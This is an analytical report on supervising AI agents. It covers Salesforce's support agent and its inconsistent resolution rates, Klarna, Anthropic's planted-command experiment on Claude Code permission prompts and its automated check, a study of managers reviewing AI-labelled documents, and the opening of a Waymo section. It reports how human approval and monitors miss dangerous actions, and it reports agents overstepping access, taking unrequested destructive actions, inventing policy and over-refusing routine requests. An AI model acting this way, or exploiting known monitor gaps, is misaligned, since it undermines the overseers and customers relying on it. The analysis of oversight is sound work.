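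Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes mistakes in the transcripts that the team had not expected. Some customers wanted help with their own "live chat" software, and the agent took the phrase as a request to speak to a person. When a customer asked about a recent update, the agent cited release notes from 2018. The help site had many overlapping articles, so the team merged duplicates and deleted articles nobody had used for a year. This made the right article easier to find, though it may also have removed the only article on some rare problem.

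The agent had once recommended a competitor's product, so the team gave it a list of competitors not to discuss. The list included Microsoft, and the agent then refused to help customers connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce. The team replaced the ban with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest. That ended the refusals, but the new instruction is harder to check because a person or another model has to judge whether a reply served Salesforce's interest, whereas a script could search replies for the listed names. The instruction also leaves unclear what the agent should do when the customer's interest is different, for example when someone asks whether a cheaper plan would be enough.

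A few weeks after the launch, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the team it was being too conservative. The team began to expand faster and fix problems as they came up. Soon there were too many conversations to read, so the team had to rely on dashboards, surveys and tests.

Slowey later pushed customers towards the agent too quickly. On 29 September 2025 Salesforce removed the search bar from the help site, so customers had to ask the agent instead. Semjonova reports in *What Is Coming Next for Salesforce’s Infamous Help Portal?*, an article for the trade site Salesforce Ben, that only 1.7 percent of visits had involved a search. But customers complained that the agent was slower and less reliable, and Salesforce restored the search bar on 14 November. The help site gets more than 60 million visits a year, according to Salesforce's *The #1 agentic help solution*, so 1.7 percent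 is about a million visits a year.

### When a customer gets a person

Customers can ask for a human support engineer at any point in the conversation, and the system also hands them over if they swear or show other signs of frustration. Some subjects go to a person regardless of how the conversation is going. These include contract renewals, according to Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations*, and outages, according to its *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We're Just Getting Started*. Salesforce says requests for a higher limit on how much other software can connect to a customer's account also go to a person. The agent passes on a summary so the customer doesn't have to repeat the problem.

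At first, the agent handed only 1 percent of conversations to a person. Slowey told VentureBeat that the team was "literally high fiving each other" about this until it read the conversations. Frustrated customers had been asking for a human while the agent kept trying to help. The team made it easier to reach a person, and hand-offs rose to about 5 percent. At 45,000 conversations a week, that is about 2,250 hand-offs instead of 450. Joe Inzerillo, the company's chief digital officer, says customer satisfaction went up as a result.

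In April 2025 Slowey said that the hand-off rate, then 4 percent, was deliberate and that Salesforce did not want to lower it. A newer target may create pressure to lower it. In March 2026 he said that the agent resolved 62 percent of cases and that the goal was 80 percent by the end of the year. Semjonova describes three possible outcomes of a conversation: the customer drops out, gets a person, or has the problem resolved. Eight percent dropped out, so if these outcomes cover every conversation, 30 percent went to a person. If the agent resolved 80 percent and the same share dropped out, only 12 percent would go to a person. Salesforce could reach the target by improving the agent's answers, but also by repeating its original mistake of making people harder to reach.

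### The published resolution rates

The resolution rate that Salesforce reports for this agent fell by more than 20 points in less than a year. Salesforce was still using a figure of 63 percent in spring 2026, in an article about moving support staff to other jobs. In June, when it announced a ready-made version of the agent for other companies, Salesforce put the rate at 70 percent. Some of its articles are undated, but the number of conversations shows their order:

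| Conversations since launch | Date | Resolution rate | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 500,000 | April 2025 | 84% | Salesforce |
| 1 million | July 2025 | 84% | VentureBeat |
| 1.7 million | Around autumn 2025 | 76% | Salesforce |
| 2.6 million | Before March 2026 | 63% | Salesforce |
| 3.3 million | March 2026 | 62% | Semjonova |
| 4.3 million | June 2026 | 70% | Salesforce |
| Over 5 million | After June 2026 | Over 63% | Salesforce |

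Salesforce did not define "resolved" when it reported that 84 percent of conversations were resolved. Another 4 percent went to a person, which leaves 12 percent that were neither resolved nor handed over, probably because the customer left.

The company changed how it measures resolutions in mid-2025. Since then, according to Semjonova, it has used a survey at the end of the chat that asks whether the agent solved the problem. But Salesforce's own guide to its support metrics defines a resolution as any interaction that ends without a hand-off, and lists resolutions confirmed by the customer as a separate measure. The two definitions can give very different results because customers can close the chat without answering the survey.

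The new counting method may explain much of the fall. The agent started answering in Japanese in June 2025. Its resolution rate in that language was 87 percent three weeks later, but 77 percent by the time it had handled two million conversations overall. The general rate fell from 84 to 76 percent over roughly the same months. A change in counting would lower the rate in every language at once, but so would a decline in the agent's performance. Tableau, the Salesforce subsidiary whose software displays these figures, gave the rate as both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" in the same paragraph.

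Some of the decline could also be real. Removing the search bar led people to use the agent when they would rather not have, and they were presumably more likely to give up or ask for a person. The published rates therefore don't show whether the agent was better or worse in March 2026 than a year earlier.

The later figures are also hard to reconcile. If the agent resolved 62 percent of all 3.3 million conversations up to March and 70 percent of all 4.3 million up to June, it must have resolved 96 percent of the million in between. If it had then resolved 63 percent of all five million, it must have resolved only a fifth of the next 700,000. Neither result is believable, so the rates must cover different periods or use different definitions. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* notes that the 70 percent figure has no stated period or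 independent audit. It advises buyers to ask how often customers come back with the same problem.

Semjonova also writes that the agent had deferred 1.9 million conversations to humans by March. That would be 58 percent of the 3.3 million, but the agent can't have deferred 58 percent if it resolved 62 percent. The 1.9 million probably includes all the cases that people handled, even those that never reached the agent. In May, *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) reported that the agent had handled four million inquiries, twice as many as people had.

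### One log, several rates

Suppose 1,000 customers open a chat with an agent in one week:

- 80 leave before asking anything.
- 200 get a person, including 60 who asked for one straight away.
- 250 say in the survey that the agent solved their problem.
- 50 say that it did not, and leave.
- 420 get an answer and close the chat without responding to the survey. The following week, 120 of them come back with the same problem.

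The firm can calculate at least six resolution rates from this log:

| What counts as resolved | Number | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every chat that did not go to a person, including abandoned ones | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Chats with a question that did not go to a person | 720 of 920 | 78% |
| As above, minus customers who said the problem was not solved | 670 of 920 | 73% |
| As above, minus customers who came back | 550 of 920 | 60% |
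| Only customers who said the problem was solved | 250 of 920 | 27% |
| Customers who said so, as a share of those who answered the survey | 250 of 300 | 83% |

The firm could also reach 84 percent (720 of 860) by leaving out the 60 customers who wanted a person from the start. Salesforce has begun to count such customers separately, which is reasonable because the agent never had a chance to help them. But a firm that starts excluding them from its resolution rate can't compare the new rate with the old one.

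Counting abandoned chats as solved can make an improvement look like a decline. Semjonova reports that Salesforce's abandonment rate has fallen from 26 percent to 8 percent. If 260 of the example's 1,000 chats were abandoned and the other 740 were divided in the same proportions as before, the first rate in the table would be 84 percent. It would fall to 80 percent as abandonment dropped to 8 percent, even though more customers were staying to ask their question.

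Most of the uncertainty comes from the 420 customers who said nothing. The agent solved between 27 percent of the problems, if it helped none of these customers, and 73 percent, if it helped them all. Because 120 of them came back, the upper limit falls to 60 percent. The firm could narrow the range further by having support engineers judge whether the agent's answers were right in a random 100 of the 420 chats. This would take perhaps a day or two and give the overall rate to within about five points either way.

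Firms that sell agents often count a conversation as a success when the customer stops replying. Microsoft counts a session as a success if the user doesn't respond and the agent's own logic determines that it succeeded. Salesforce's rule for billing other companies is similar to the third rate in the table. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Salesforce has offered since July 2026 to charge them $2 per resolution. A resolution needs at least two turns of messages, no explicitly negative final feedback and, unless the final feedback is positive, no escalation to a person. A text chat counts as resolved two hours after the customer stops replying. Martin asked whether this includes someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and Salesforce replied that it can't see why a customer leaves.

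A company with the log above would pay $1,340 for 670 resolutions, assuming every chat with a question had enough messages. That includes $240 for the 120 customers whose problem was not solved. If those customers fell silent again after their second visit, the company would pay another $240.

Repeat contacts are therefore worth tracking, but this would be difficult on Salesforce's own help site, where about 90 percent of conversations are with people who have not logged in. Salesforce can't easily tell when two of these chats come from the same customer. In March Slowey was about to make the agent available inside Salesforce's products, where users are already logged in. He expected its answers to improve because it would know who was asking. Repeat contacts should also be easier to count there.

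### From 9,000 support staff to 5,000

In 2025 Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff said on a podcast that the company had cut its customer support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, HR Dive reports. He had earlier suggested that about half of the 9,000 could move to other roles, such as sales, according to Martin's *Half of Salesforce's 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be "Redeployed"*. Salesforce says the team shrank through attrition and redeployment, with hundreds of employees moving to growing parts of the business. VentureBeat put the number of redeployed support engineers at 500 in July 2025. If that is close to the final number, most of the other roughly 3,500 people left and Salesforce did not replace them.

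Some of those who moved now do work the agent is not supposed to do. Ankita Piludaria, a former support engineer, works on contract renewals. When customers say they are leaving because of a technical problem, she can often tell them how to fix it or whom to ask.

The agent is unlikely to explain the whole 44 percent cut to the support team. Tableau reported in 2025 that support cases had fallen by 5 percent since the launch, despite a 2 percent rise in traffic. Salesforce's support team receives around two million requests a year, so 5 percent is about 2,000 a week. The agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week and resolving 84 percent of them, or about 38,000. Most of these conversations evidently did not replace a support case. The customers would otherwise have read an article, asked a colleague or done without an answer. The agent's answers are still useful to them, but don't free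 much of the support team's time. Salesforce may have had other reasons to cut the team, or the remaining staff may be handling more cases each.

Benioff says customer satisfaction has stayed steady, and Salesforce says its agent scores about as well as its human staff. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the staff get more of the difficult cases and customers who leave without comment don't give a score.

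### The work of an agent manager

*To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) argues that companies need a new kind of manager for agents, much as the spread of software created product managers, and includes Salesforce among its examples. According to a summary in PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, an agent manager chooses performance measures tied to business results, checks the agent's output for accuracy and bias, audits its decisions against company policy, and has it retrained when its performance drifts. The role is also meant to settle whether the developer, the business unit, the IT department or the risk managers are responsible for a bad decision, which might otherwise be unclear.

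At Salesforce, several people share this work. Their dashboard tracks 35 measures, including response times, hand-offs and satisfaction, and updates every two hours. The team saw from it that the agent took 14 seconds on average to respond, and they halved that time in less than a year. In the first weeks Emily Winslow, a director on the team, spent hours each day reading transcripts. The team also introduced weekly performance reviews.

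Stauber, who leads the company's AI operations team, describes a more specialised job, the evaluation manager. Twice a month, evaluation managers put several hundred invented questions to the live agent. They base the questions on real support cases and searches, and support engineers and product experts help define what a good answer to each must contain. An AI model then grades the agent's first reply pass or fail on whether it is relevant, correct and complete. The managers read the failed replies and label what went wrong, such as a wrong product or a factual error, so that engineers or writers can fix it. They report a combined score every month.

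The questions also serve as a regression test. Before Salesforce released the agent on the help portal for Slack, its workplace messaging service, an evaluation manager wrote 96 new questions. The agent had to do at least as well on these as on the existing set, and the new questions then became part of the regular tests.

Stauber reports that the share of replies that passed rose from 60 percent in October 2025 to 76 percent in a later test. The managers sometimes find "false failures", correct replies that the test marked wrong, much as BNY's reviewers sent back correct payments. Stauber describes the managers reading only failed replies, so they are less likely to notice when the AI grader passes a wrong answer.

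A better score on these questions also doesn't guarantee better answers to customers. The team fixes the articles and instructions behind the failures it finds, so the agent will tend to improve more on the test questions than on others. The test covers only the first reply, while early conversations sometimes ran to eight or ten turns. Semjonova's *Salesforce Made These Mistakes With Agentforce So You Don’t Have To* quotes Paul O'Sullivan, a senior Salesforce executive, as saying that Salesforce customers' agents often drop from 80 to 90 percent accuracy in testing to 50 or 60 percent in live use. Stauber plans to score whole conversations, including real ones, which would help with both problems.

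When Stauber needed to double the evaluation team, he recruited from Salesforce's support engineers, who know the products well enough to spot an answer that is plausible but wrong. If the company keeps replacing support jobs with agents, though, it will eventually have fewer experienced people to recruit from.

### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna lets shoppers buy now and pay later. In February 2024 it announced that its new AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, or two-thirds of the total. CX Dive reports that the average resolution time was under two minutes, and Klarna claimed that the assistant could do the work of 700 people. Klarna had laid off workers and paused hiring.

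These launch figures measured volume, speed and labour saved, but not whether the answers were right. The speed figure is ambiguous, because the average time can also fall when customers give up sooner. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it repeated Klarna's documentation accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. He described it as basically a filter in front of customer support.

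In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, describes his new plan. Customers would always be able to reach a human, and Klarna was recruiting for what he called an "Uber type of setup", in which people work from anywhere in Sweden and choose their own hours. Pay started at 400 kronor, about $41, presumably per hour. Klarna was looking for students, professionals and entrepreneurs, and Siemiatkowski thought some of its customers might want the work. The pilot had begun with two people. One goal was to replace the thousands of customer service workers Klarna employed through outside firms.

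Klarna denied that it had abandoned its strategy. "We're very much still AI-first," a spokesperson told Ivanova. The company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring the freelance customer service workers. Another spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, response times had improved by 82 percent since its launch, and repeat issues had fallen by 25 percent.

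Klarna was right about the division of work. Two freelancers made no difference to an assistant that handled millions of chats, and its share of inquiries was the same as at launch. If the pilot grew as planned, the new workers would mainly replace outsourced staff. But Siemiatkowski's admission was about quality, which the assistant's share of inquiries doesn't measure.

The 25 percent fall in repeat issues is better evidence of quality, but Klarna did not say how common they were before. The figure would also fall if more customers gave up without getting their problem solved. The average could also have improved because the assistant handled simple questions well, even if customers with complicated problems were worse off than before.

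These figures date from May 2025, so they don't show what share of its work Klarna gives to AI in 2026 or whether flexible staffing has grown beyond the pilot. Salesforce has since contrasted its own approach with Klarna's, saying that Klarna replaced 700 customer service employees with AI in 2023 and was hiring again less than a year later. But Klarna published its claim about 700 people in February 2024 and announced the new recruitment 15 months later. The claim also described the amount of work the assistant did, not the number of employees it replaced.

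### Which cases go to people

Klarna says that AI "solves the easy stuff" while its experts "handle the moments that matter". That aim is reasonable but too vague to use for configuring an agent or checking whether the agent followed it. Salesforce's rules on renewals and outages are more useful because an auditor can search the transcripts for conversations on those subjects and see whether each one reached a person. A payments company could write similar rules for disputed charges or customers who say they can't pay.

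Choosing in advance which subjects go to a person also means deciding whose losses matter. Salesforce loses revenue when a renewal is botched, so it has an obvious reason to assign renewals to people. Wrong advice about a technical setting may do more harm to the customer than to Salesforce, and the agent usually handles those questions alone.

Both companies also promise to connect customers to a person if they ask, which protects customers who know that something has gone wrong. That wouldn't have helped the Air Canada customer who relied on the airline's chatbot when it made up a refund policy. Ivanova recounts that the airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's actions but had to pay the customer $880. To catch such errors before customers act on them, a firm has to check answers that nobody has complained about.

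## Two experiments on how well people review the work of agents

Checking an agent's work protects a firm only if the reviewers notice the mistakes. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether reviewers do this by planting mistakes and counting how many they caught. Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into the approval requests that its coding tool, Claude Code, shows to users. Emma Wiles of Boston University and three colleagues from Boston Consulting Group gave managers finished documents containing errors and varied what they told the managers about the author.

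### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code can show the user a permission prompt, which asks them to approve a single command or file change before it happens. For the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

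Just 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. Anthropic put the same commands to an automated check, in which an AI model judges each action before the agent takes it. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check let through. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
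|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone. Testers stopped about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise. Testers were therefore poor at catching what this check missed, at least under the conditions of the experiment.

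Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits what people in the field call approval fatigue, in which users who have answered many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

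Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when each tester would see the command. If it chose at random, the earlier prompts probably caused the difference. If not, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A firm that cut the number of prompts from 50 to five might therefore raise the share of dangerous commands its employees catch from 5 percent to 17, which is still very low.

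### Why people approve without reading

Automation bias is one likely reason for the low starting rate. Someone who has used a coding agent for months and seldom seen it do damage may approve out of habit in a new session. Some testers may also have read the command and not understood what it would do. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it recorded only whether each person approved.

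Third, not reading may have been a sensible use of the testers' time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* describes a mathematical model in which workers weigh the effort of checking against what they personally gain from it. Even without any bias, these workers can delegate more and check less than their employer would want. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two workers can verify an answer may also lead one to check carefully and the other hardly at all.

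If one command in 2,000 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes 20 seconds, a developer would have to read for about 11 hours to find one dangerous command. That time would seem wasted to a developer whose manager rewards finished code, but it may be worth it to a firm that could lose its customer database.

The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss dangerous commands. Warning employees about automation bias may help those who approve prompts out of habit, but it won't give more time to a developer who has two hundred prompts to answer before a deadline. Showing fewer prompts, each more likely to matter, would help with both problems. Neither remedy would help someone who can't tell that a command is dangerous.

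### Where people do use their judgement

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the company first described its automated check, gave an earlier figure of 93 percent. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time.

As with BNY's payment reviewers, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 999 of every 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them.

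The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks. A user may reject a plan because it is too ambitious, leaves out a feature or needs another draft, but has little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. Anthropic hasn't published an experiment in which it planted serious flaws in plans, so nobody knows how often people would catch them.

It still makes sense to ask people about plans, because they usually know what they want better than they know which command will achieve it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to list the decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions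 about how to carry out the work.

A typical session had about four instructions from the user, each followed by around ten actions. Not every action needs permission, but reviewing one plan instead of approving individual steps could replace dozens of small decisions with one that the user is better equipped to make.

Experienced users seem to have moved in this direction on their own. In earlier usage data from Anthropic, they let Claude Code approve its own actions more often than new users did, and also interrupted it more often. These habits are compatible because a developer can stop approving each action and still interrupt when the work goes wrong. But this only works if the developer is watching, and in the Microsoft interviews hardly any developers watched an agent while it worked.

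Expertise probably helps too. In sessions that Anthropic's model rated as expert, each instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five in novice sessions. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. But the same model rated both expertise and outcome from the transcript, so it may have rated some users as experts because their sessions went smoothly.

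Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents sometimes depart from their plans, so a firm that approves plans also needs a way to check individual actions. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, a clerk could decide how to handle the 20 missing brackets, for example by paying for 480 and asking the supplier about the rest. Software could then compare every payment with that decision, and the clerk would separately approve the few payments above €5,000. The clerk would answer perhaps three requests a day instead of a hundred, each about something a clerk understands.

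### How the automated check became the default

By the time Anthropic ran its experiment, many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. In June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, so those sessions had no human review for the automated check to replace.

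Anthropic originally meant the check for these users. In a test on 52 risky actions from its employees' real sessions, the check missed about nine (17 percent). Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that the check could not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The experiment with testers used a typical reviewer as the comparison instead of a careful one. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. In late October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise customers had to switch it on themselves at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Administrators can set one mode for the whole firm or turn the check off.

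The check lets actions that look safe go ahead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. In effect, Anthropic has moved its users from approving every action to supervising by exception, and software chooses the exceptions.

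### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic built the check, published the results itself, and has a commercial interest in them. It sells Claude Code, and customers will use more of it if agents can work for hours without stopping. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the check produced about 25 percent more finished code changes. If the planted commands resembled the dangers that the check's rules describe, the software had an advantage.

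Other tests suggest that this advantage was not enormous. The older version of the check caught 83 percent of the 52 real risky actions, not far below 89 percent. But with so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The check missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

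The figure for people is less certain. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers whose own database is at risk may well read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them and the planted command was clearly dangerous, which may have made them more likely to catch it.

Real dangers can be less obvious. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the account. A check blocked the command. To notice the danger, a human reviewer would have had to know what the role allowed.

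The testers' disadvantages would have to be extreme to account for the whole gap. If developers working on their own code stopped four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop 54 percent, still well below 89 percent. But a reviewer must also let harmless commands through, since a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent and be useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped in this experiment. The older version of the check blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, a rate most users could tolerate.

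Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session involved and whether the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. The figure for sessions with the automated check was 2.4 percent. These sessions involved people's own work, which answers one objection to the experiment, but the users had chosen how to supervise their agents. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, manual approval would look worse than the automated check even if both worked equally well.

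There is therefore good evidence that the check works better than the way people usually approve commands. The evidence doesn't show that it works better than a careful expert with time to think, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A firm can follow that advice only if it decides beforehand which changes count as high-stakes and keeps the number small, because employees who have to review everything carefully will soon go back to approving 97 percent of it.

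### The same documents from a tool, an AI employee and a person

A manager reviewing a finished budget has minutes rather than seconds, and usually knows the subject. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether this kind of review gets worse when a firm calls its agent an employee. BNY's "digital employees" are a prominent example of the practice. Wiles heard of it at a conference in October 2025, where two human resources executives recommended it as a way to raise productivity, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026).

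Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment that recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, 813 of whom gave usable responses. About a week after an opening survey, they had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors, which were job descriptions for human resources managers and budgets for finance managers. One group was told that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Another was told that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human who reported to them. Within each field, the groups reviewed the same documents.

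Across all these managers, the label made no statistically significant difference, but it did seem to matter for the roughly 23 percent whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, reports that in the version of the paper published in July 2026, these managers detected about 16 percent fewer errors when the author was labelled an AI employee rather than a tool. A later version apparently puts the drop at 17 percent, the figure Heil (2026) gives in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post named after the paper.

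"Error detection" here is a score that also penalises false alarms. A March draft of the paper explains that it combines recall, the share of the errors that a manager found, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that were real errors:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 15 errors and a manager flags ten passages, six of which are wrong. Recall is 40 percent and precision is 60 percent, so the score is 0.48. In the draft, managers who thought they had used a tool also averaged 0.48. For managers at firms with agents on the chart, the score fell from 0.44 with the tool label to about 0.37 with the AI employee label. This difference is smaller than the gap between either score and a perfect 1. With either label, managers missed many errors or flagged correct passages, although the time limit must explain part of this.

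### Why the result needs repeating

The 16 percent drop comes from a small part of the sample. If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at firms with agents on the chart, only about 187 people did, or roughly 62 for each label. People differ a lot in how well they proofread, and if individual scores typically lie 0.2 from the average, two groups of 62 would differ by about 0.036 by chance alone. The drop of 0.07 is about twice that, which suggests a real effect, but another sample could easily produce a much smaller drop.

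Looking at subgroups also makes false positives more likely. A researcher who divides a sample in ten different ways, with no real effect in any of them, has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one "effect" at the 10 percent significance level. Wiles and her colleagues chose their subgroup because they expected the label to matter only where people take the idea of an AI employee seriously. But Heil notes that the subgroup comparison was not the main one they had registered before the experiment.

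The registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), planned for about 260 people per label. It balanced the groups by field, by how often people review others' work and by how often they use AI, but not by whether their firms list agents on a chart. One label in the subgroup could therefore have had better proofreaders by chance. The researchers reduced this risk by adjusting for a short proofreading test that everyone took beforehand.

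Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. The March draft found no comparable drop when the author was Alex, the human employee. Dividing managers by industry, company size or use of AI did not produce the same pattern. The managers who caught fewer errors also took less responsibility for the documents, as the researchers' theory predicted. However, this evidence comes from the same 187 or so people, so it can't replace a new sample.

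The wording also gave the two groups different histories with the system. In the March draft, finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. A manager could reasonably trust a system with six months of experience more than a new one, whatever its title. A repeat of the experiment should give the tool and the AI employee the same history.

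Even a successful repeat would not show that putting agents on an organisation chart makes managers careless. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but firms chose their own charts. Firms that list agents tend to be larger, are more often in technology or finance, and encourage AI use more. Something about these firms other than the chart may make their managers respond to the label. To test the effect of the chart, a large company could add agents to the charts of some randomly chosen departments and plant errors in the work of every department.

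### Passing the work on

Managers at firms with agents on the org chart were also more likely to want somebody else to check a document when it was labeled as the work of an AI employee rather than a tool. Heil reports that the share rose from 50 percent with the tool label to 72 percent with the employee label. Wiles told Dunham that managers were "kicking it down the road" because they already felt the work was not their job.

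That may be too harsh. Krass reports that 98 percent of the comparison group asked for another review when asking was free, but only 45 percent did when it had a cost. According to the March draft, managers in the costly version earned money by asking if they had found less than half of the errors and lost money if they had found most of them, so those who had done worse had good reason to ask. A manager who knows that a review was superficial and sends the document for another is doing better than one who signs it.

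Whether the AI employee label leads the firm to miss more errors depends on the second reviewer. Suppose a manager finds 40 of 100 errors under the tool label and passes on half of the documents, and a colleague finds 40 percent of the errors left in those. Together they catch 52. Under the AI employee label, the manager finds 34 and passes on 72 percent of the documents, and together they catch 53, slightly more, but use more of the firm's staff time. If the colleague assumes that the manager has already done the work and finds only 20 percent of the errors left, the totals are 46 under the tool label and 44 under the AI employee label. The experiment ended before anyone did a second review, so it can't show which case is more realistic.

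The shift in responsibility is harder to excuse, because a firm can't discipline software. Asked to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents, managers at firms with agents on the chart gave themselves about 9 points fewer under the AI employee label and gave the AI system about 8 more. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that a human has to be responsible for the process. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner, which is easy to arrange and a good idea even if the 16 percent result turns out to be due to chance. Firms also have little to lose by dropping the employee label, since it did not make managers in the experiment more eager to adopt AI.

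### What a reviewer needs in order to judge

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that firms and AI developers ask people to supervise agents without giving them the means to do it. A reviewer has to know what the agent is trying to achieve, what it has already done and what the next action would change. That takes knowledge of the work and enough attention to think slowly rather than react out of habit. But agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the person supervising them is often also trying to get a job done.

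Mitchell and colleagues also think that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. People tire and stop reading over an afternoon, and over months they lose the skills they no longer practise. Newcomers may never acquire those skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach future agents that bad actions are acceptable.

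The two experiments support only parts of this argument. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about tiredness. The testers' low rate at the start is consistent with a lack of context, since they were working on unfamiliar code, but Anthropic did not vary how much context they had. It could test this by showing half of the testers a plain description of what each command would change, then comparing how many dangerous commands each half stopped.

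Neither experiment tested whether people lose their skills, because each measured a single review session. To test that, researchers would have to plant errors in the work that the same reviewers check over a year or more, and compare those reviewers with colleagues who still did some of the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of automation and on interviews, including those Passi helped conduct with Microsoft's developers.

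In the document experiment, the managers had the expertise and all had the same 20 minutes, but some may have checked less because they felt that the work belonged to somebody else. If that result holds up, reviewers will also need to know that the decision is theirs, as well as having better screens and more rest.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that asking a person to approve every step doesn't work. They want developers to add pauses at important points and help people regain an overview of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, keep their skills in use and train them to recognise fatigue. Anthropic's solution is instead to ask people much less often. This spares their attention, but they may know less about what the agent has been doing when a request does arrive. Under the new default, Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the check has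 blocked it three times in a row. By then something has gone wrong with the task, and the user may not have looked at it for hours. Anthropic's testers answered a steady stream of prompts, so their results don't show how well people handle a rare one.

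## Waymo's remote assistants and its fleet of driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a central team that answers questions from its cars. A car sends a question when its software can't interpret a situation with confidence. Nobody watches the cars continuously. Any one car may need help only occasionally, but the team stays in practice because it handles requests from thousands of cars.

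Waymo's robotaxi fleet is a large, AI-run operation that people supervise by exception, though it works on streets rather than in mailboxes and databases. Waymo has also told a US senator how many remote assistants it has on duty, while firms with office agents rarely disclose comparable figures.

### How a car gets an answer

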